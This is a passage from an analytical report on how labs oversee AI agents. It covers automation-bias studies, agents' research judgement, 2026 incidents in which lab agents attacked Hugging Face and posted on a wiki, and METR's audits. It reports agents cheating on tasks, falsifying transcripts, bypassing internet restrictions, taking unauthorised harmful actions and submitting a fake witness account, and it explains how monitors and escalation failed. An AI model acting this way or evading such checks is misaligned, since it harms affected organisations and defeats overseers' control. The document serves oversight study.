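The analysts chose between good options, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have refused a bad one. Other studies have used suggestions that were wrong or of little use to test automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly.

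In the largest study, Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro ran five experiments with 3,132 participants, according to TecnoAndroid. Participants answered difficult questions and could always say they didn't know. People who saw the AI's suggestions, which were deliberately wrong, said "I don't know" far less often. Their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without AI, and their confidence nearly doubled. Paying for correct answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly. Many people couldn't have answered these questions anyway, whereas an engineer usually knows something about the code she is approving. But she also has more reason to trust her agent, because it is usually right.

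The Transmitter reports that in a study of 50 professional mammography readers, the six most skilled became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used an automated detection tool. Six people are too few to show how common this is, but the result is evidence against assuming that the best reviewers will be the hardest to mislead.

Even a machine that does not deceive people may not improve the decisions they make with its help. Green and Chen (2019) gave people pretrial case files, some with an algorithm's risk score and some without. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), participants anchored on the score, which did not make their decisions more accurate and in some conditions widened the racial disparity in them.

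The number of options a system offers can also affect how people oversee it. In *Don't blame me* (2026), people oversaw a system that proposed one, two, four or six possible actions, and they could reject all of them. They did so in 22 of 700 decisions when there was one option, and in only six to 11 of 700 for each larger number. A low rejection rate is not a problem if the options are good, but participants also made better decisions with one option than with several, perhaps partly because a yes-or-no choice is easier to get right by luck. The experiment gives no reason to expect an engineer to decide better when an agent offers her six versions of a change instead of one.

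### Skill and accountability

People can reject a bad suggestion only if they have the skill to recognise it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation makes a system harder to oversee because the people in charge of it lose their skills once they stop doing the work. They still have to step in when the machine fails.

The best recent evidence comes from Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026), who ran randomised experiments on developers learning a new programming library (a package of ready-made code). Bodkin and colleagues report that, in these experiments, developers who used AI understood the library less well, were worse at reading and debugging code, and were not significantly faster on average. Reading and debugging are the skills a reviewer needs. Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) similarly found that people who relied on a language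 model to write essays remembered less of their essays and felt less ownership of them.

Neither study tests Bainbridge's claim directly. She was concerned with experienced operators whose skills fade, while Shen and Tamkin studied people who had not yet acquired the skill. Their result applies most clearly to a lab's new engineers, who may never learn the codebase the way their seniors did. It may also apply to the seniors, who have to keep learning the code as agents rewrite it. Nobody has followed a lab's experienced researchers for a year or two to see whether they get worse at spotting errors.

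Kathleen Mosier and colleagues (1996) tested whether accountability reduces automation bias. People who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less bias. Bodkin and colleagues cite this as a reason to expect that auditing researchers' understanding would also encourage them to maintain it. The finding concerns how accountable people feel, so putting an engineer's name on a change may do little if she regards it as the agent's work.

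Accountability may work by making people check, which helps only those who can tell a right answer from a wrong one. That would partly reconcile Mosier's result with the weak effect of payments and penalties in the wrong-suggestion experiments. If so, a lab can't substitute accountability for skill. Engineers who have lost track of the code would spend longer on each review and still approve the faulty change to the scoring program.

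### One task and a lab under deadline

The analyst study didn't test volume, though Pistillo and colleagues cite it to support their claim that the volume and speed of agents' output push reviewers towards rubber-stamping. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* likewise argues that approval of each decision degrades into rubber-stamping as the number of decisions grows. In the study, each analyst had about an hour to complete one project, and the agent's arguments alone swayed most choices. An engineer managing hundreds of agents, like Boris Cherny, has only a minute or two a day for each. Time pressure probably makes people follow agents more, but this experiment can't show by how much.

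The analyst study could also overstate what happens at a lab. Anthropic deliberately gave the agents strong preferences and used only one task. UA.News' *Analysts chose AI’s position in 86% of cases* also notes these limits. An agent without such instructions might lay out both options and leave the choice open. Lab researchers know their own field better than the analysts knew the invented cooperative, and they can often try both methods and compare the results. Over months of work with an agent, they may also learn where it tends to make mistakes.

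Those same months could make them less careful, because they have little reason to check an agent's next answer after it has been right a hundred times. A single session can't show which effect is stronger. A lab could find out with a seeded-flaw test, which plants known errors in work that people are about to approve. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of this kind on a lab's human reviewers.

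### Agents as judges of research

If researchers mostly adopt the agent's choice of method, the quality of the research depends on how well the agent chooses. Models have become somewhat better at this in an Anthropic test where they suggest next steps and Claude judges the suggestions. At moments when the researcher had taken a detour, Claude preferred the model's suggestion in 51% of cases for a model from November 2025 and in 64% for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

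The 64% would be a misleading guide to how often an agent should overrule a researcher, because the figure was only about 20% where the researcher had chosen well. If researchers choose badly at a share *b* of moments, the judge would prefer the model's step in

0.64*b* + 0.20(1 − *b*)

of all cases. If 10% of their choices are bad, that comes to 24%. For the model to win half the time, researchers would have to choose badly at about 68% of moments. This is only a rough guide, because Anthropic selected clear successes and failures and most decisions lie somewhere in between. The judge also knew how the researcher's step had turned out but could only guess what the model's would have led to.

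*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark from P-Zero Research, measured how well 20 AI models and 24 human experts design experiments and interpret the results. It used eight problems typical of AI R&D, such as choosing training data or adapting a trained model. The model or expert decided what to try, and a separate coding agent, the same one for everybody, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100 chip. At least two experts tried each problem, and their best attempt became the baseline.

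The main score is a compute multiplier. If the expert needs 40 chip-hours to reach a certain result and the model needs 20, the model scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final results, regardless of the computing power used, have doubled relative to the experts' only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration, so the recent jump is mainly in how quickly models reach a good result.

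This is strong evidence that agents can choose experiments well when a program scores the outcome. In a lab, researchers often have to decide for themselves what counts as progress. Jaffe and Sherburn imitated this by hiding the scoring method in four of the problems. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Neither drop is statistically significant, because there were only four problems. The experts could also see the scoring method, so the lower figures understate how the models would compare with experts under equal conditions. Still, the drop fits Redwood Research's finding that agents can complete much longer tasks when the work is easy to check.

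### Reading results and choosing problems

Jaffe and Sherburn found that models were worse than experts at judging whether a result meant anything, which is the most relevant weakness they found for reviewing research. Two training runs with identical settings can end with different scores, because training involves random choices. The humans who made the strongest attempts measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than it. Claude Fable 5.1, another of the leading models, rarely repeated an experiment with different random choices.

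For example, suppose the scores of identical runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, and an agent tries 20 changes once each, none of which makes a real difference. The best of the 20 will score almost 1.9 points above the true level on average. If the agent mistakes this for a real improvement and reports it, the engineer sees a gain of nearly two points in the summary and has no reason to doubt it unless she asks how many changes the agent tried. A reviewing agent prone to the same mistake might not ask either.

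A reviewer who can predict how an experiment should turn out can more easily notice a result that looks too good. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier runs. Models have closed about half the gap between the error from repeating the previous score and the minimum error that random variation allows. On the current trend, they would close 90% of that gap by October 2030, which is much slower progress than expected from their compute multipliers.

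Agents may also misreport results on purpose. In Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Claude Opus 4.8 monitored about 1,600 transcripts of research agents and found attempts to cheat in 39 of them (2.4%). Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8's misbehaviour still tends to appear in its written reasoning, but warns that this might not hold for future models. Jaffe and Sherburn designed their tasks and instructions to discourage cheating, and their automated auditor found none in the final submissions of the four leading models.

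Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 submissions by models, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, which weakens this as a criticism of the models. Most people and the better models combined known methods, which may be sensible with 40 hours on one chip.

TasteVal also gives every participant the problem to solve, so it can't show whether agents would choose worthwhile problems. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 proposals by AI agents with the research that human communities went on to pursue in four areas, including code generation and automated research. The agents fell well short of the human level, and using up to 17 times as many agents didn't close the gap. They were better at finding the directions a community would work on than at turning those directions into the specific approaches it adopted. *AI Can Learn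 Scientific Taste* (2026) reports more encouraging results. The researchers trained a model to judge ideas by how often other scientists cited them, and its judgement carried over to later papers and to fields outside its training data.

These results are compatible, since a model may learn to recognise a promising idea before it can produce one. Both studies define good taste by what other researchers found worth pursuing or citing. That makes them less useful to a lab deciding how much judgement to hand over to agents, because popular ideas can be wrong and the lab may most need a safety experiment that few researchers favour.

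*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) came closest to testing whole research projects. The researchers gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol turned out much the same.

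Opus 4.8 had scored 0.84 on TasteVal, close to the best experts, so good experimental judgement on problems with a clear score evidently doesn't guarantee acceptable research on open ones. Two cases are too few to show how often agents fail, newer models may do better, and authors may favour their own approach to a question. But these authors were unusually well qualified to judge because they had worked on the same questions. A lab that gives such questions to agents from the start will have fewer people who can draw on that experience to judge the answers.

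## How oversight performed in the incidents of 2026

In 2026, agents from several labs acted on outside systems without authorisation. These incidents tested parts of oversight that experiments leave out, such as whether a warning reaches somebody who can stop the work and how soon the lab tells the people affected. Most of the dates in the table come from the labs.

| Incident | Who noticed first | When the lab understood and acted | When others heard |
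|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face | OpenAI began stopping the evaluation on 19 July and made the connection on 20 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July; OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July |
| OpenAI incident at Australia's Medicare portal, June | – | OpenAI learned of it in August | OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September |
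| Three breaches by Anthropic's Claude models, from April | Anthropic, in a review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | Anthropic began the review and stopped all cyber evaluations on 23 July | Anthropic told the public on 30 July |
| A fourth Claude breach, January | Anthropic, while gathering transcripts for METR | Anthropic found it in August and widened its search | Anthropic told the public on 9 September |
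| Google incident, May | – | – | Google confirmed it in September |
| OpenAI's agents post on a German wiki | Outside researchers | OpenAI didn't say what it had known or when | The researchers published on 4 September; OpenAI acknowledged it the next day |
| OpenAI agent reaches the internet during a training run, 20 September | A monitor, within 15 minutes | A person was reviewing it 3 minutes later; staff stopped the run about 2.5 hours after that | OpenAI published a report on 25 September |

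### Six weeks of warnings

The attack on Hugging Face is the best documented of these incidents. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws when agents that were supposed to work separately began communicating through a shared message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

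In its technical report, OpenAI describes several warnings before the attack:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and found cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a cyber evaluation and identified an improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.
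- On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed an internal service. Responders found the next day that somebody had taken administrator-level control of it, so they shut it down and fixed the weaknesses they knew about.
- On 7 July, cyber evaluations resumed. The attack on Hugging Face began four days later.

People at OpenAI noticed the problem three times. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or didn't grasp its significance, although one team had seen such activity in May and responders had identified a board in June. They treated the outage as a security fault in one service. Their repairs happened to wipe the board, but the agents went back to the same evaluation and soon built another.

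Given these events, the formula for the monitoring chain needs another factor, the chance that a person who recognises a problem acts on it. If people acted only half the time, the 34% in the earlier example would fall to 17%.

OpenAI could also have looked more closely at the tasks it set. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the attack. If staff had reviewed the results of earlier runs, they might have removed many of the impossible tasks without needing to read any transcripts.

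OpenAI already had AI monitors that read agents' written reasoning, but it did not run them on these evaluations. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This claim is plausible, but OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour. An earlier alert would have helped only if staff had acted on it, which they did not do on 27 June.

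The retrospective review also found that agents had attempted complex cheating more and more often during a training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack. Training then reinforced the cheating, much as the faulty scoring program would.

In roughly 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated in its investigation, agents had falsified part of what the transcript appeared to show. All the falsification METR saw was small in scale, but it is still a concern because monitors and human reviewers depend on these transcripts.

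OpenAI concedes that it should have responded faster to some early signals. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The account of who decided what comes from OpenAI, which hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings. METR did not examine the company's response because OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and excluded it.

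METR sent two of its own staff and one person from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The investigators had the same problem as the lab's own reviewers, even though they were studying a single incident. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it.

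### Outsiders often noticed first

Hugging Face detected and contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents had carried out the attack.

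Two days later, OpenAI received the alert that helped it discover its role in the attack. Agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems, separate from the attack, had triggered the alert. If those agents had left OpenAI's systems alone, the company might have taken longer to discover its role. Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation, so it might eventually have traced the attack to OpenAI on its own.

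Outsiders also uncovered the wiki incident. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the Nightingale Collective and other researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by agents on a site for German software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour.

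Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't say what it had known about the wiki or when it learned of it. The company denied that its lawyers had pressured employees to keep quiet. Without knowing when OpenAI learned of the wiki, outsiders can't tell whether the monitoring failed or whether staff knew about the posts and the company chose not to publish. Better monitors would help only if the monitoring failed.

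On 9 September, Fortune (2026) reported that researchers had found more affected sites and that the agents involved again seemed to be OpenAI's. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that by late September OpenAI had acknowledged dozens of incidents beyond the Hugging Face attack. Some had affected government websites in the United States and Australia.

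OpenAI notified the Australian government of the Medicare incident at least ten weeks after it happened in June, and had known about it for at least ten days by then. A lab may need some of that time to establish the facts, but OpenAI told Hugging Face on the same day it made the connection. Google confirmed its May incident at least three months after it happened.

Anthropic found its own incidents, but only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. It began reviewing transcripts two days after that disclosure, when the earliest of the first three breaches was about three months old. To disclose quickly, Anthropic had AI agents search roughly 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet.

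That search missed a set of transcripts, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Staff came across them in August while assembling material for METR, an outside investigator, and found a fourth breach that was by then about seven months old. They found the transcripts because METR needed the records, though Anthropic might have found them anyway.

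Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, or about 2%, for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. This result is encouraging, but finding four known incidents is only weak evidence that the search would catch others. A search that catches only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about one time in twenty. Anthropic also designed this search after it knew about the four incidents.

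### Labs and their contractors

All four Anthropic breaches happened in cyber evaluations that the same outside partner had built. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic ran the models without the classifiers and monitoring it normally uses to prevent misuse.

Anthropic later admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It said it should also have set explicit boundaries in its instructions, checked that the environments were sealed and used monitoring that could intervene in real time. A contractor may have made the original mistake, but Anthropic was responsible for deciding whether one layer was enough.

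Claude's own behaviour also contributed to the incidents. Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet, and was sometimes willing to take harmful actions to complete its task. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that Claude Mythos 5's recklessness worried Anthropic most. A lab therefore can't assume that an agent will stop when its instructions turn out to be wrong.

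The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol live internet access for a cyber evaluation and named the networks they were allowed to attack. The agents took two actions that AISI had not authorised. OpenAI notes that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could and couldn't use the internet, and AISI considers this a possible contributing cause. AISI wrote the instructions and OpenAI had trained the model, so neither organisation controlled everything that determined the agents' behaviour.

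Pistillo and colleagues write that the year's loss-of-control incidents all originated in internal deployment, but the AISI case, if counted among them, did not. A lab can monitor every agent on its own platform and still miss what its models do when an evaluator tests them, unless the lab and the evaluator have agreed who watches the transcripts and who can end the test.

### From alert to stop

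After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI wrote clearer rules for when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. Its monitors now page researchers and security engineers automatically. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The incident of 20 September tested these changes. An agent that was supposed to have no live internet access sent questions to a public chatbot during a training run. A monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person was reviewing the alert 3 minutes later.

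The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), this caused confusion about whether the run should have been stopped. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert, about eight times as long as it had taken to detect the problem and alert a person.

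If OpenAI classed the alert as one of the most severe, its staff took five times as long as the new rule allowed. It may have put the alert in a lower category, since the known harm was slight. Either way, the automatic stop may have made people slower, because a run that keeps going after an alert can look as if the system has cleared it. A lab could avoid this by naming one person who must decide whether to stop the run whenever the automatic stop fails.

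The September response was still much faster than the one in the summer, when more than six weeks passed between the first sighting of the message board and the attack. OpenAI's safety case, its argument that the run was acceptably safe, had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch it if it did. The model got past the network restriction, and monitoring caught it.

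Oversight may not have caught every incident. Kahn reports that the research firm Transluce AI found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not responded to requests for comment when he wrote.

A lab that decides to stop a model still has to find every copy. OpenAI reported by 23 July that it had shut down all workloads using the family of models behind the Hugging Face attack. It then identified another version and shut it down on 29 July, nine days after linking its agents to the attack.

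### Pauses and other responses that worked

Both companies stopped valuable work in response to these incidents. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which according to Kahn had begun in late July. The company also moved staff to security, safety and alignment, and on 26 August it was still holding back its largest planned run. OpenAI says these measures caused significant costs and delays.

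The September pause was broader. OpenAI stopped all training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested its systems further. It also decided not to resume training the model involved, even though the scoring had correctly penalised the agent's behaviour. That decision went further than fixing the technical gap required.

Anthropic stopped all cyber evaluations on the day it found transcripts suggesting that Claude had reached the internet. It later paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, for a shorter time, its internal ones. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that it also paused some training. In October, Anthropic decided to remove internet access from all internal evaluations until it had confirmed that its safeguards and monitoring worked, according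 to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*.

These pauses are good evidence that a lab can slow down despite competition. They are weaker evidence that labs will pause before something goes wrong, since each one followed an incident. The labs also decided for themselves when it was safe to restart.

OpenAI also restricted access to the weights of the models behind the Hugging Face attack and removed the available copies from their original locations. It now requires monitoring of agents' reasoning in all training and evaluations that use tools and involve models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. This requirement closes the gap that left the July evaluations unmonitored.

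After pausing internal use of a model built for long tasks, OpenAI also tested some of its new monitoring by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One of the misses was an agent's unsuccessful and unjustified attempt to get into other employees' computing resources, which some security teams might have rated as more severe. Because OpenAI already knew about the situations it replayed, the test is weaker evidence of how the safeguards would handle new ones.

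The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra came earlier in the process than the other responses. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had dropped a public release planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Testers found the problem, and those with authority over the release acted on it before the public could use the model.

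This is how the upper part of the oversight chain is meant to work, and nobody had to read most of the agents' transcripts for it to happen. But refusing a public release doesn't prevent a lab from using a model internally, where most of the year's known incidents began. OpenAI also continued to develop the Astra line, and by November it was describing the work behind GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Why the known incidents are a biased sample

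A list of incidents mostly leaves out the cases in which oversight worked. Suppose agents attempt 1,000 dangerous actions and a lab's monitors block 990 of them. Of the ten that get through, outsiders notice six and the lab notices four. The published list would show ten failures, most of them discovered by outsiders, even though the lab stopped 99% of the attempts. Anthropic's monitor blocked about 21,000 actions in August, though many were probably harmless.

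The sample also reflects where people looked. Anthropic first reviewed cyber evaluations in which Claude might have had internet access, and so found breaches of outside systems. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes further cases, which the company found when it extended its review to other evaluations and internal use. These included submitting sensitive forms on real websites and getting around restrictions on data. Some involved websites run by US government agencies. Anthropic notified those agencies and also briefed the White House.

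Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the four breaches and says their real-world impact was minimal. ITmedia reports that in one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented witness account through a police tip form about an unsolved murder. The form's filter marked it as spam, so it never reached an investigator. Anthropic notified the Philadelphia police on 8 October, the day before it published its review. The company runs evaluation tasks hundreds or thousands of times, which brings out rare behaviour that a shorter test would miss. A lab that tests less or searches fewer records would have fewer incidents to report, whether or not its agents behaved better.

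Companies also choose what to publish. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said other companies will decide whether to disclose vulnerabilities that agents find in their systems, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. Anthropic left out some details and the names of affected organisations, partly at those organisations' request. Companies have good security reasons to withhold this information, but doing so makes the cases harder for outsiders to count and compare.

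OpenAI argues that the industry has no standard for disclosing such behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR has called on companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers. Until labs use the same threshold for disclosure, a company that publishes more incidents may simply be more open than its competitors.

The known incidents may also overstate how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. Many took place in evaluations where testers had switched off safeguards to measure what a model could do. In a later test based on the same evaluation, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when run with the instructions and software used for ChatGPT.

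Other failures are probably missing altogether. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases, but includes only those where an agent clearly acted against the user's intention. If an agent honestly chose the wrong sample of tests for a scoring program, the mistake would not qualify. It would also leave no trace on another company's systems, so nobody outside the lab could report it.

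## What outsiders can verify and require

An honest mistake in a scoring program may leave no trace outside the lab. Outsiders can then learn of it only if the lab shows them its records or a law makes the lab report it. Labs have opened their records mostly to METR, which accepts no payment for its risk assessments. Labs do give METR access to their models and tokens to run them, and METR also uses these for other research. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. It therefore doesn't depend on the labs for money, but it can inspect a lab only with the lab's consent.

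### Checking a lab's own argument

The least intrusive way to inspect a lab is to review a case it has already written. Anthropic gave METR both the full and the redacted drafts of a report on sabotage by its models, so METR could see what the public version left out (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025).

A later review was more critical. In its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating R&D in any field. METR concluded in May that the report did not adequately support this claim.

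Many of its objections concerned a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. It said that the survey had too few participants, that the answer options were too coarse, and that the questions were poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. If, for example, 15 people took part and none thought the model could replace a researcher, up to a fifth of all staff might still think so, by the 3/*n* rule for random samples.

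METR also objected that Anthropic's argument left out the danger that AI could greatly speed up research before it could automate all of it. Six months later, this was the main question in METR's investigation of the company.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field. The tests are the better evidence. Labs publish little about their internal work, so a lack of public reports is a poor guide to what their agents can do there.

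Anthropic's case rested largely on non-public evidence, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR saw some of this evidence through other collaborations but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the public report. METR wrote the updated review because it expected Anthropic to revise that report. METR recommends reading the original review, which describes the report as Anthropic first submitted it.

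### Agents inside four companies

In a pilot study, METR looked at the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between mid-February and mid-March 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the risk of rogue deployments, in which agents run without the company's knowledge or permission. Pistillo and colleagues quote the report's finding that internal agents plausibly had the "means, motive, and opportunity" to start small rogue deployments.

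METR published this in May, less than two months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The finding shows that outsiders with access can identify a risk before an incident makes it public, though it didn't predict that attack. METR also says the companies removed nothing else important to its conclusions, except where the report notes it.

METR staff stress-tested some of Anthropic's monitors in March and, with a colleague from Redwood Research, some of OpenAI's in October. They found new weaknesses at both companies, but METR (2026) judged that it would be very hard for current models to defeat Anthropic's monitors.

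### How METR measured Anthropic's pace

In its next risk report, published in August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists. Anthropic also rated the risk from automated R&D as low, but was less confident in that rating because its best tests had become too easy for its models.

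METR reviewed the misalignment section in October and the section on automated R&D in November. It had also read a private version of the report and other internal data, and concluded that the 186-page public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Someone with only the public version could not have established this.

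On the same day in November, METR published the assessment of Anthropic's pace that led forecasters to bring their dates forward. Its staff had worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They could examine benchmark scores for unreleased models, computing used for training, gains in algorithmic efficiency, headcount, pull requests and spending on agents. They also interviewed about 15 key staff, within a scope agreed beforehand that excluded particularly sensitive topics. Two Anthropic researchers met METR frequently and spent much of their time collecting and analysing data for it. METR would have struggled to understand so much in eleven weeks without them, but their help also meant that Anthropic took part in the analysis.

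METR's most concrete evidence was the AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It was much less sure how much of the acceleration came from AI, and its figure of about 80% is closer to a judgement than a measurement.

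The forecasters' 1.7-fold speed-up follows from these numbers. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have reached a pace of 1.2 without AI, so AI multiplied the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. With the same 80% share, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall acceleration gives an AI speed-up of 1.2 to 2.1.

Staff gave far higher figures in informal Slack polls. Those using the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into them and individual productivity is different from the company's overall pace.

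METR acknowledges that its estimate of a doubling could be too high or too low. The index covers tasks that are easy to grade, so progress on messier research may be slower, and Anthropic's earlier pace may have been unusually low. But some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact. Most, but not all, of those who worked on the project agreed with the estimate.

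### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions freely and say whether they depended on the missing material. METR concedes in its summary, which appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. Much of the unpublished evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have reached a different conclusion from it.

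The public evidence is even weaker without the unreleased models. Zvi points out that the scores of released models alone could support a different account, in which Mythos brought a single jump and the pace otherwise stayed the same. Three unreleased models that finished training between July and October make that account hard to defend. If Anthropic releases them, outsiders can test them and check at least this part of METR's case.

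Pistillo and colleagues report that METR had also planned to verify how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety, but that this check was dropped midway through the project. This is a serious loss because staff time and computing power are among the few measures of a lab's commitment to safety that an auditor could check against its records. OpenAI's 77% rise in safety work, for example, is the company's own count. A lab might reasonably hide its total computing power from competitors, but it could disclose the share used for safety without revealing the total.

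Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of progress by AI. In a filing for its planned share sale, the company told investors that it might soon cross this threshold. Three days later, Ajeya Cotra of METR, commenting on her colleagues' report, said she thought it already had. Outsiders can argue about the threshold, but Anthropic decides when it has been reached and how to respond. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, promised a report "in the coming weeks" on where the company stands.

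### Why labs keep evidence confidential

McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says that details of what is driving the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. That would worsen the risks METR was investigating.

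Safety is a stronger reason for redaction than commercial sensitivity, which a company can always claim. A recipe for faster AI research could be dangerous in the hands of a less careful lab. But outsiders may need the same information to judge the risk. METR's view of possible bottlenecks, for example, changed several times as it learned more, and without the redacted analysis other experts can't tell how easily it might change again.

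Confidentiality also protects against theft and misuse. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic argues some information would help malicious actors, and worries that evaluators who also work for other companies could leak details of its models' architecture. Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later systematically probed METR's public infrastructure. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

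These are good reasons not to publish everything, but they don't justify keeping it from every outsider. A lab could show a government agency what it won't show competitors, as Pistillo and colleagues propose. The agency would need to keep the information secure and have staff who understand it.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, covers some internal use of AI models. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The framework must also explain how they review risks before deciding to use a model extensively inside the company.

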